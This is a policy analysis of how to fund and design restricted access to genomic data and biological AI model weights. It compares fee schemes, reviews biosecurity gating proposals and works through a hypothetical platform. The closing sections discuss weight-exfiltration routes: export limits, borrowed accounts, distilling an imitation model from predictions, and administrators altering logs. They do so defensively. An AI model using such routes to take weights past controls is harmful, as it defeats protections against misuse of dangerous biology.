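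UK Biobank doesn't pay the whole storage bill, because Amazon Web Services, its cloud provider, donates storage credits. A customer this large would also get a discount on the assumed price. But the donation could easily be worth more than the contract for running the platform.

### Who pays

NIH pays for dbGaP and charges no access fee. If each of the 47,200 requests for genomic data in the 2023 fiscal year took two hours of staff time, review alone would need more than 50 full-time employees. Britain's statistical platforms also run largely on public money. Free access is simple and fair, but more applications don't bring in more money, so a popular service can develop long queues.

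UK Biobank charges each project according to the data it uses:

| | First three years | Each extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: questionnaires, measurements and health records | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Tier 2: adds genotypes and blood tests | £6,000 | £2,000 |
| Tier 3: adds scans and whole genomes | £9,000 | £3,000 |
| Students and researchers in lower-income countries | £500 | £175 |

UK Biobank charges £1,000 for each additional institution for the first three years. Researchers also pay for computing, storage and moving data off the platform. Prices have risen considerably since Medicines Discovery Catapult (2020) listed fees of £250 to apply, £1,500 for data and £500 for bulky files such as scans. UK Biobank introduced the current fees in April 2021.

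The fees still don't pay for the resource itself. UK Biobank's *Costs & financial support* says they are meant to recover only the extra cost of handling each application. It also says that building and managing the resource has cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The government and Wellcome have been the main funders. In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Vallance said UK Biobank keeps charges low because its principle has been to give people access.

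Some of the fee income also comes from the resource's own funders. In 2023 the MRC, a public body that helps to fund UK Biobank, ordered £10,500 worth of access for its researchers. Such fees mostly move public money from one budget to another.

Even a £500 fee can be more than a month's salary for a researcher in a poorer country, according to Devex's *'World’s most comprehensive' health database opens to LMIC researchers*. UK Biobank therefore set up a fund, backed by drug companies, to pay these researchers' fees. Research Professional News' *Donor-funded scheme aims to redress geographic imbalance* reported in 2024 that the fund had $70,000 to $90,000, enough for roughly 110 to 140 applications. Researchers in low- and middle-income countries had run only about 50 projects in the previous 12 years, so the fund could increase that number considerably.

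The cost of computing may be a bigger obstacle than the access fee. New projects received £1,000 of computing credit, twice the reduced fee, but UK Biobank promised this only until summer 2026. A group whose access fee is waived could still run out of money before finishing an analysis unless it finds other help.

### Host universities and American agencies

The cost of using an American research data center depends heavily on where the researcher works. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, the Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly. Host institutions pay for the administrator, output checking and some related costs, and may pass all of this on to users.

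Other agencies set their own prices. BEA, which produces the country's economic accounts, expects to charge $7,744 for a project's first year in fiscal year 2027 and $2,032 for each later year. The first year costs more because it includes contracting and background checks. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges at least $3,000 per project, plus $1,800 for each person who needs a background check. According to NCHS's *Fees and Invoicing*, students get no discount, and the fees often don't cover the full cost of the service.

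The center's own charge can be much larger. PFSRDC's *Data Access Fees*, from the center at the University of Pennsylvania, lists $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year as the customary charge for outsiders, while the university's own researchers pay nothing. A three-year project with health statistics would therefore cost a single researcher at the university $4,800, and someone from a college outside the center's consortium roughly $50,000 to $65,000.

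Universities can reduce these costs by joining a consortium. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program* describes a membership fee that covered four projects, with awards of up to $5,000 towards other costs. But a small college may not have four projects. America's DataHub planned a pilot in 2023 to explore new funding models and support underserved institutions, beginning with a study of what potential users needed.

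Canada's version is cheaper. CRDCN (2024) lists a charge of about C$3,620 per project, which the researcher's university pays in full. An AI developer that wants a wide range of researchers to apply should copy this arrangement rather than the American one, ideally with a public grant for universities that can't afford the charge.

### UK Biobank's platform finances

Wellcome initially gave £20 million for the platform. In 2024 it made a further grant towards the provider's extra costs, computing credits for researchers, and the development of automatic output checking. The platform grew from fewer than 50 researchers in February 2021 to about 16,500 in 2025.

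In January 2026, UK Biobank extended DNAnexus's contract by two years without inviting competing bids. The price was £6.2 million, with £4.8 million for existing services and £1.4 million for development. Find Tender's *Extension of agreement for the management of an informatics platform* (2026) gives UK Biobank's reasons. DNAnexus and its licensors own the software, and UK Biobank's licence ends with the contract, so nobody else could have run the platform. Moving more than 4,000 active projects to another provider would also have caused serious technical problems.

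These are good reasons for the extension, but they result partly from the original contract. The price doesn't look extravagant, at £2.4 million a year for existing services, or about £145 per user. But UK Biobank would have had little bargaining power if DNAnexus had asked for more. A developer that hires an outside operator should secure the right to keep using the software after the contract ends, and test moving to another provider while it still has time to switch.

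The 2026 closure added unbudgeted costs. UK Biobank's oversight committee mentions a "direct and serious financial impact" but gives no total. Besides the waived charges and the legal fees in China, the charity paid for about 112,000 letters to participants. At normal prices, the six-month extension for every project would be worth £500 to £1,500 per project, or £2 million to £6 million for 4,000 projects. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because many groups wouldn't have bought an extension.

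Halting new applications also interrupted fee income. If 4,000 projects each pay an average of £1,000 to £3,000 a year, fees bring in £4 million to £12 million a year. Each month without applications would then delay £330,000 to £1 million in fees, or somewhat less after discounts.

Researchers probably bore a larger share of the cost. If 20,000 researchers earning £50,000 a year each lost a week's work, the lost time would be worth around £20 million, as much as Wellcome's original grant for the platform. A custodian that considers only its own costs will therefore spend too little on preventing a closure.

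### From 20,000 users to 200

Checking outputs by hand would add about £200 per user to UK Biobank's yearly costs:

80 × £50,000 ÷ 20,000 = £200

Spread over 4,000 projects instead, the yearly cost of 80 checkers would be £1,000 per project, as much as a Tier 1 project already pays per year. Automation could cost far less. The automatic check is estimated at £2 million over three years, according to Find a Tender. That is about £670,000 a year, or a sixth of the cost of 80 checkers, although the airlock and the people who review difficult files will cost extra.

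A platform for model weights would have fewer users to share the costs. If it had 200 users and somehow needed all 80 checkers, each user's share would be £20,000. It would need fewer, because the earlier estimate of five to six checkers for 100 researchers implies about 11 for 200. But they would have to understand attack code or virology, so they would probably earn more. The following budget uses invented but plausible figures:

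| Cost | Assumption | Total per year | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output checking | 11 specialists at £100,000 | £1.1 million | £5,500 |
| Security | 10 staff at £100,000 | £1 million | £5,000 |
| Applications, legal work and support | 6 staff at £50,000 | £300,000 | £1,500 |
| Computing | 8 processors for 1,000 hours per user, at £2 per processor per hour | £3.2 million | £16,000 |
| Total | | £5.6 million | £28,000 |

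A large AI company could easily afford £5.6 million, but few academic groups could pay £28,000 per person. The total depends heavily on how much computing each user needs. If each user needed eight processors all year, computing would cost about £140,000 per user and the whole service would cost about £30 million. Sharing processors would reduce the cost, since many interpretability researchers can use one loaded copy of a model, but people fine-tuning large models would often need processors to themselves.

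Cutting the computing budget could also weaken security. Yale School of Public Health's guide to UK Biobank lists prohibitive cloud costs as one possible reason for an exemption from the download ban. If a weights platform is too expensive to use, researchers will have a similar argument for getting their own copy. Providing free computing may therefore do more to keep the weights in one place than hiring another security guard.

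### What the payment rules encourage

UK Biobank currently collects its access fee only after it approves an application, so a refused application brings in no fee. The £250 charge in 2020 was fairer because applicants paid it when they submitted the form. UK Biobank's fees are probably too small compared with its grants to distort its decisions, but an operator that depended on £28,000 from every user would be reluctant to refuse anyone. Such an operator should charge for the review whatever the result, and have someone other than the reviewers manage the budget.

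Fees can also encourage safer choices. NCHS charges more for more years of data, which gives researchers a reason to request only what they need. UK Biobank charges the Tier 3 fee for any project with permission to download data, and projects on the reduced fee can't request downloads. An AI developer could make platform access free and charge anyone who receives the weights the full cost of inspections. It would still have to refuse unsafe applicants who could pay.

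Charging for project amendments would work badly for access to model weights. NCHS allows two amendments per project and charges $750 for each one after that. This is tolerable for a planned statistical study, but people probing an unfamiliar model would ask for very broad permission at the start to avoid the fees.

Grants avoid the pressure to approve applications, but they expire. *Using the 'five safes' to structure economic evaluations of data governance* explains that the benefits of spending on governance are hard to measure because they are widely dispersed and depend on context. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant can count published papers but can't see the leaks the money prevented. Short grants suit model weights better than genomes, because a three-year grant may cover the whole period in which a model needs protection.

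Funders may also expect something in return. The four companies that helped fund UK Biobank's genome sequencing could use the platform about nine months before everyone else. In Manitoba, MCHP (2026) charges government projects less for analysts' time because the province helps maintain its repository. Both arrangements are open and defensible, but they would be troubling if the funder were also the subject of the research.

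If an AI developer pays for its own gatekeeper, a customer who spends millions on the developer's products could get approved quickly while a critic waits months. The developer could obstruct the critic without rejecting them, by leaving the checking team short of staff or providing too few processors for a thorough test. To make this harder, the operator should publish waiting times and computing allowances separately for the developer's customers and everyone else.

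### Funding an independent operator

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to host models whose developers follow suitable access procedures. She also wants funders to pay for new platforms where necessary. Her framework, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts.

Free hosting is a sensible subsidy for academic groups, which may otherwise publish a model's weights because they can't afford to host it. It gives them a practical reason to accept restrictions. A large AI company already has the computers it needs, so free hosting would do little to change its behaviour. For such companies, outside money is useful mainly for keeping decisions about access independent.

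Universities could share the cost through membership fees. IRIS, a data institute at the University of Michigan, includes access in its members' annual fee and charges outsiders $1,250 per person a year, or $625 for students. But most universities could not afford membership of a weights platform at £28,000 per user. A government could pay instead, but it might want the operator to favour its own security agencies or avoid findings that embarrass a national company.

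Developers could share the cost. If five split the £5.6 million equally, each would pay £1.12 million, and the operator could survive one of them leaving over a critical paper. They should commit the money for several years, with no right to reduce it because they dislike a decision. A government or foundation could pay the reviewers, so that the people approving projects don't depend on the companies. An application fee of £1,000 from 300 applicants would raise £300,000, enough for the applications, legal work and support in the budget above, although waivers for students and poorer institutions would reduce the total.

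The operator should also keep a reserve for closing down. If its funding stops suddenly, it will still have the weights and will need staff to guard them until it deletes them or hands them over.

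## Designing restricted access for one set of weights

Most of the detailed proposals for restricting AI models concern biology. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request, but a model that only predicts proteins or DNA cannot detect its user's intent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model, such as deciding who may use it.

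### Proposals for biological models

The most complete proposal is the framework Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2026. It sorts biological models into four risk levels. The checks on a user depend on the level and on whether the user receives the weights or only sends queries to a hosted copy.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the weights | Who may send queries |
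|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory tests of its designs | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs the model | The same users, if they have a reason |

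To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also give a reason would join a video call or show government ID, and provide some evidence of being a scientist, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the provider would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the user's plans. Companies that make DNA to order already check customers in a similar way. For dangerous sequences, they often require more than level 4 would, including a signature from a biosafety officer.

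Level 2 is the weakest part of the framework. Anyone with a university email address could probably download a general model at this level. Fine-tuning one such model, Evo 2, on viruses made it better at predicting them. A developer should therefore set the level by what the model can do after some cheap fine-tuning. Carter concedes that there is no established method for assigning levels, and a developer who wants many users has a reason to choose a low level.

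Bloomfield and colleagues would control the training data instead. They propose five biosecurity data levels for newly created pathogen data. Nearly all biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 covers measurements such as which species an animal virus can infect, and level 3 covers data on how well human viruses spread or escape immunity. Level 4 is for data on variants that do these things better than natural viruses.

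The controls come largely from health privacy. Level 2 users would need an accredited identity and a hardware key. From level 3, somebody would have to approve each use, and researchers would work on a secure platform. The scheme would control access to data rather than to finished models, but it would also affect weights, because researchers who trained a model on high-hazard data on the platform couldn't take its weights away. The scheme assumes that laboratory measurements contribute most to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from sequence data.

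*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system modelled on banks' duty to identify their customers and watch for signs of money laundering. A researcher's institution would vouch for them, software would compare the model's outputs with known pathogens, and staff would look for behaviour that didn't fit the stated project. For example, a vaccine researcher who generated something like an influenza protein could carry on after a review, but someone who did so while claiming to study mitochondria would face more questions. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had banned.

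Under the scheme, users would only send queries. It should be better than a committee at noticing when someone changes what they're doing after approval. Feldman and colleagues accept that the scheme can't work for models with public weights, and that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people.

*Disseminating biological AI models* (Gitter, 2025) argues for repositories that hold the models themselves. Gitter wants models to be open unless someone identifies a specific biosecurity risk. Approved users could download the risky ones from a controlled-access repository, much as they download genomes from dbGaP. If a model would be too dangerous even for that, he thinks researchers should foresee this and not build it. He calls Hugging Face's gates "quite good", which seems too favorable because they check very little on default settings.

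*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also suggests letting credentialed researchers download weights, but is sceptical of licences. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

### Programmes already running

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) explains that only approved enterprise customers in the United States could use it at first, and that eligible organisations anywhere could apply from September. Users send queries and don't receive the weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, they work through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or, with separate approval, their own programs. The Discovery tier is for everyday science and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier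 biology and includes the newest model. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to get Research access. Users can't share logins or build the model into products for outsiders.

OpenAI's *Request access* form, from the preview period, emphasises how the applicant's organisation is run. Applicants need a person accountable for safety, controls against misuse by insiders, and a way to withdraw access promptly. Whoever submits the form must show government ID. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier, where vetted organisations use the company's general models for biology.

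Approved users of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, do receive the weights. At its announcement in May 2024, researchers could use the model only on the company's server. *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* report reposted by Human Progress, explains that the company restricted access partly to protect commercial interests, since a sister company uses the model to look for drugs. Scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the results. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that the company then released the code and the weights, but limited the weights to non-commercial organisations.

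Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 request form asks for the applicant's name, an organisational email address and a website that confirms the organisation exists. The company aims to reply within two or three business days, and Boston University tells its researchers to expect a wait of a few hours to a few days. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier unique to the request, which could help Google trace a leak. Recipients may share the weights only within their organisation.

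This shows that a developer can send marked weights to vetted researchers within days. It is a weak test of screening for dangerous users, because the form mainly keeps companies out. Gitter warns that mixing commercial interests with biosecurity makes the risks harder to assess.

Such programmes are still unusual. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI systems refuse hazardous biology questions, notes that neighbouring fields verify users through their institutions but that nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity.

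### Objections and replies

Restricting a model achieves little if somebody else can rebuild it from public data. Cost is one barrier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which in a DNA model may be a single letter of the sequence. A model with 40 billion weights and an assumed trillion tokens of training data would need

6 × 40 billion × 1 trillion = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

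Assuming one processor does 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs £2 an hour, this takes about 167,000 processor-hours and costs roughly £330,000. Few individuals could pay that, but many companies and any government could. Fine-tuning an existing open model would be much cheaper.

A developer can reply that it will restrict only models that depend on something outsiders can't get. The best candidate is new laboratory measurements, which Carter treats as a reason for a higher risk level. But *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a model might acquire the same ability from data on distantly related organisms. The developer can check this by training a small version without the measurements and seeing how much worse it performs. If it performs almost as well, the restriction probably isn't worthwhile.

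Gating may also favour large firms. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute among the first customers for GPT-Rosalind. A drug company can easily show that it has a compliance process, while a small lab may not have one. Carter reports that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists reduced dependence on a few providers as a benefit of open weights, but it opposes releasing the weights of the most capable models openly.

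Defenders of gating can reply that hosting helps people who can't afford the computers to run a model, especially if it's free. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives defensive projects free use of the model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, non-profit and smaller teams can apply. OpenAI also offers free seats to eligible academic labs, but only at American universities, and this plan doesn't let a lab query the model from its own programs. Feldman and colleagues suggest that institutions sponsor independent researchers and take responsibility for them, which would mainly help researchers who know someone at an institution.

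Finally, a voluntary scheme doesn't bind other developers, and academics have reasons not to join. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, explains that these committees reward open weights and mostly wouldn't count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A lab would also have to keep paying for hosting. Most scientific journals require open data and tools, but they can make exceptions. Carter gives the example of a study in *Science* on how AI-designed sequences might evade DNA sellers' checks, for which Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS arranged tiered access to the riskier data and tools.

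Feldman and colleagues propose that funders make vetting a condition of grants, which would reach most universities but miss many companies. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board whose data rules bind every scientist, and they accept that other countries would have to adopt similar rules. Until requirements like these exist, a single developer's restrictions are useful only while its model is ahead of open models, so the developer should decide at the start what will end the restrictions.

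### One design worked through

Suppose a company has trained a biological model with 40 billion parameters, which take up 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, and expects 200 applicants a year. The model is invented, and every number in the design is either an assumption or follows from one by arithmetic. The company starts from these assumptions:

- The training data included the company's own unpublished measurements of how mutations affect human viruses, and the company puts the model at NTI's level 4.
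- Open models will catch up in 18 months.
- Of the 200 applicants, 140 want only predictions. The other 60 want to fine-tune the model or study its internals, and 20 of them would prefer to have the file.
- Reviewers approve 120 of the first group and 40 of the second.

The company keeps the full weights on a platform and offers two kinds of access. A query service gives predictions, and a workbench lets researchers run their own code next to the model. The company also publishes a smaller version trained without any data on human viruses, for people who study plants or bacteria. NTI's framework would let it send the full weights to the 20 applicants who want them, if each had a suitable project. The company decides against this because of the risk of a leak. With 20 holders for 18 months, or 30 holder-years, and an assumed 1% chance of a leak per holder per year, the chance of at least one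 leak is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

Most of the 20 can use the workbench instead. The few who want to redesign the model can't do their projects, which is a drawback of this choice.

An independent host, such as a group of universities, runs the platform and reviews the applications. For the query service, its staff check the applicant's identity, employer and reason within five working days. For the workbench, a virologist, a computer security expert and someone who builds biological models decide within 15 working days, and a different panel hears appeals. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines and appeals, because researchers have found NIH's committees slow and hard to challenge. If a query application takes two hours, and each specialist spends three hours on a workbench application, the reviews take

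140 × 2 + 60 × 3 × 3 = 820 hours

a year, or about half a full-time job. Letting universities vouch for their own researchers would be quicker. The company rejects this because a university wants its staff to get access, and may have nobody who can judge the danger of an experiment.

The institution and the researcher both sign the agreement. The company takes two clauses from Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover a model of DNA. The first defines derivatives to include any model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs to perform similarly, so users can't escape the terms by making an imitation. The second allows legal claims for at least two years after a breach is discovered, because a leak may not surface for years. The company leaves out Google's permission to pass the weights on to other non-commercial organisations. Google also lets people accept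 the terms by using the model, which would save university lawyers weeks of work. The company requires signatures instead, so that someone with the power to discipline the user has signed the agreement.

On the platform, the host encrypts the stored weights and runs users' programs without internet access. Users log in with a physical security key from a registered computer. The workbench can export at most 200 megabytes a day in total, so exporting the full file would take 400 days. A thief who compressed it to half a byte per weight would still need 100 days. Each of the 40 workbench users can export at most 5 megabytes a day, so exporting even the compressed file through one account would take 11 years. The company also considered sending universities encrypted copies with expiring keys. Researchers could then keep using their own computers, but anyone trying to break the encryption would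 have physical access to the hardware.

The two services have different output rules. The query service compares each result with known pathogens before showing it. If the result resembles a dangerous virus and doesn't fit the user's project, a specialist decides within one working day whether to release it. On the workbench, small tables of scores leave automatically, and two checkers review everything else within three working days. Fine-tuned copies and adapters stay on the platform. The company uses human checkers as well as software because, as Feldman and colleagues point out, comparing sequences with known pathogens misses new designs, and this model might produce some. Human checkers will miss some too, and software alone would be cheaper and faster. Each user also gets at most 20,000 predictions a month, so collecting enough to train an imitation takes a long time.

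Access lasts six months, and users can renew it with a short report. The host also tests the best open models every six months. Once one of them does as well as the restricted model on human viruses, the company publishes the weights. A fixed publication date would make planning easier, but the estimate of 18 months could easily be wrong.

Outbreaks need a separate rule. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. The company can't lift restrictions on its weights for just one pathogen, because the same file covers every other virus. Instead, the host answers applications from outbreak teams within 24 hours and runs their jobs first.

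The yearly budget, again on assumed figures, looks like this:

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and support | 2 staff at £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Specialist reviewers | 540 hours at £100 | £54,000 |
| Output checking | 3 specialists at £100,000 | £300,000 |
| Security | 5 staff at £100,000 | £500,000 |
| Computing | 4 processors all year for queries and 2,000 processor-hours per workbench user, at £2 an hour | £230,000 |
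| Total | | £1,184,000 |

Security is the largest cost because the host needs about five people to keep one on duty day and night. The total is £7,400 for each of the 160 users. Charging them that much would exclude many of the small labs that gating already puts at a disadvantage. The company therefore pays the host two years in advance, so that the company can't cut the budget after an embarrassing result, and a foundation pays the specialist reviewers. Commercial applicants pay £5,000 whether or not they are approved. If 40 of the 200 applicants are companies, their fees cover about a sixth of the total.

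### Four failures

The times in this table are targets that the company has set, so they are assumptions too.

| Failure | Control that catches it | Time taken | What could get out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed account | Login check, or a monthly comparison of activity with the project | Seconds, or up to a month | Up to 150 megabytes, plus anything the borrower photographs |
| Careless upload with code | Login check, and a daily search of code websites | Immediate for misuse, up to a day to find the upload | Results already cleared for release |
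| User keeps a copy | Account closure | Same day | Predictions the user has already received |
| Administrator keeps a copy | Weekly check of storage logs | Up to seven days | The whole file |

In the first case, a postdoc lends her workbench login to a student who isn't registered. The login fails on the student's own laptop. If she also lends him her computer and security key, staff would notice only when a monthly check showed that his work no longer resembled the approved project. Between checks he could export at most 150 megabytes, less than 1% of the compressed weights. But a dangerous design can be short enough to photograph, and because workbench users see their results before any checker does, none of the controls would catch him doing so. The host can at least remove the most common honest reason for lending an account by adding colleagues to an approved project within one working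 day.

In the second case, a researcher publishes a folder of code containing the password that his program uses for the query service. The folder doesn't contain the weights, because he never had them. The password works only from his registered computer and expires after 12 hours, so a stranger can't use it. The daily search should find the folder the next day. The host then contacts him and cancels the password if it's still valid.

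In the third case, a researcher wants to keep the model after her project ends. She has no file to keep, and the host closes her account that day. But six months at the maximum rate would give her 120,000 predictions, which she could use to train an imitation. The company would probably never find out unless she shared it. If she did, the clause on derivatives would give the company grounds to sue.

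The host's administrators could more easily keep the real file. Two of them have to approve any copy, and a third person compares the storage logs with the approvals every week. If one administrator copied the file without approval, this check should reveal it within seven days. That is too late to recover the file, but the company could start warning people. Two administrators who worked together and altered the logs might never be discovered. Sending the weights to 20 universities would create the same problem in 20 more places, with administrators the company hadn't chosen and deletion certificates it couldn't verify.
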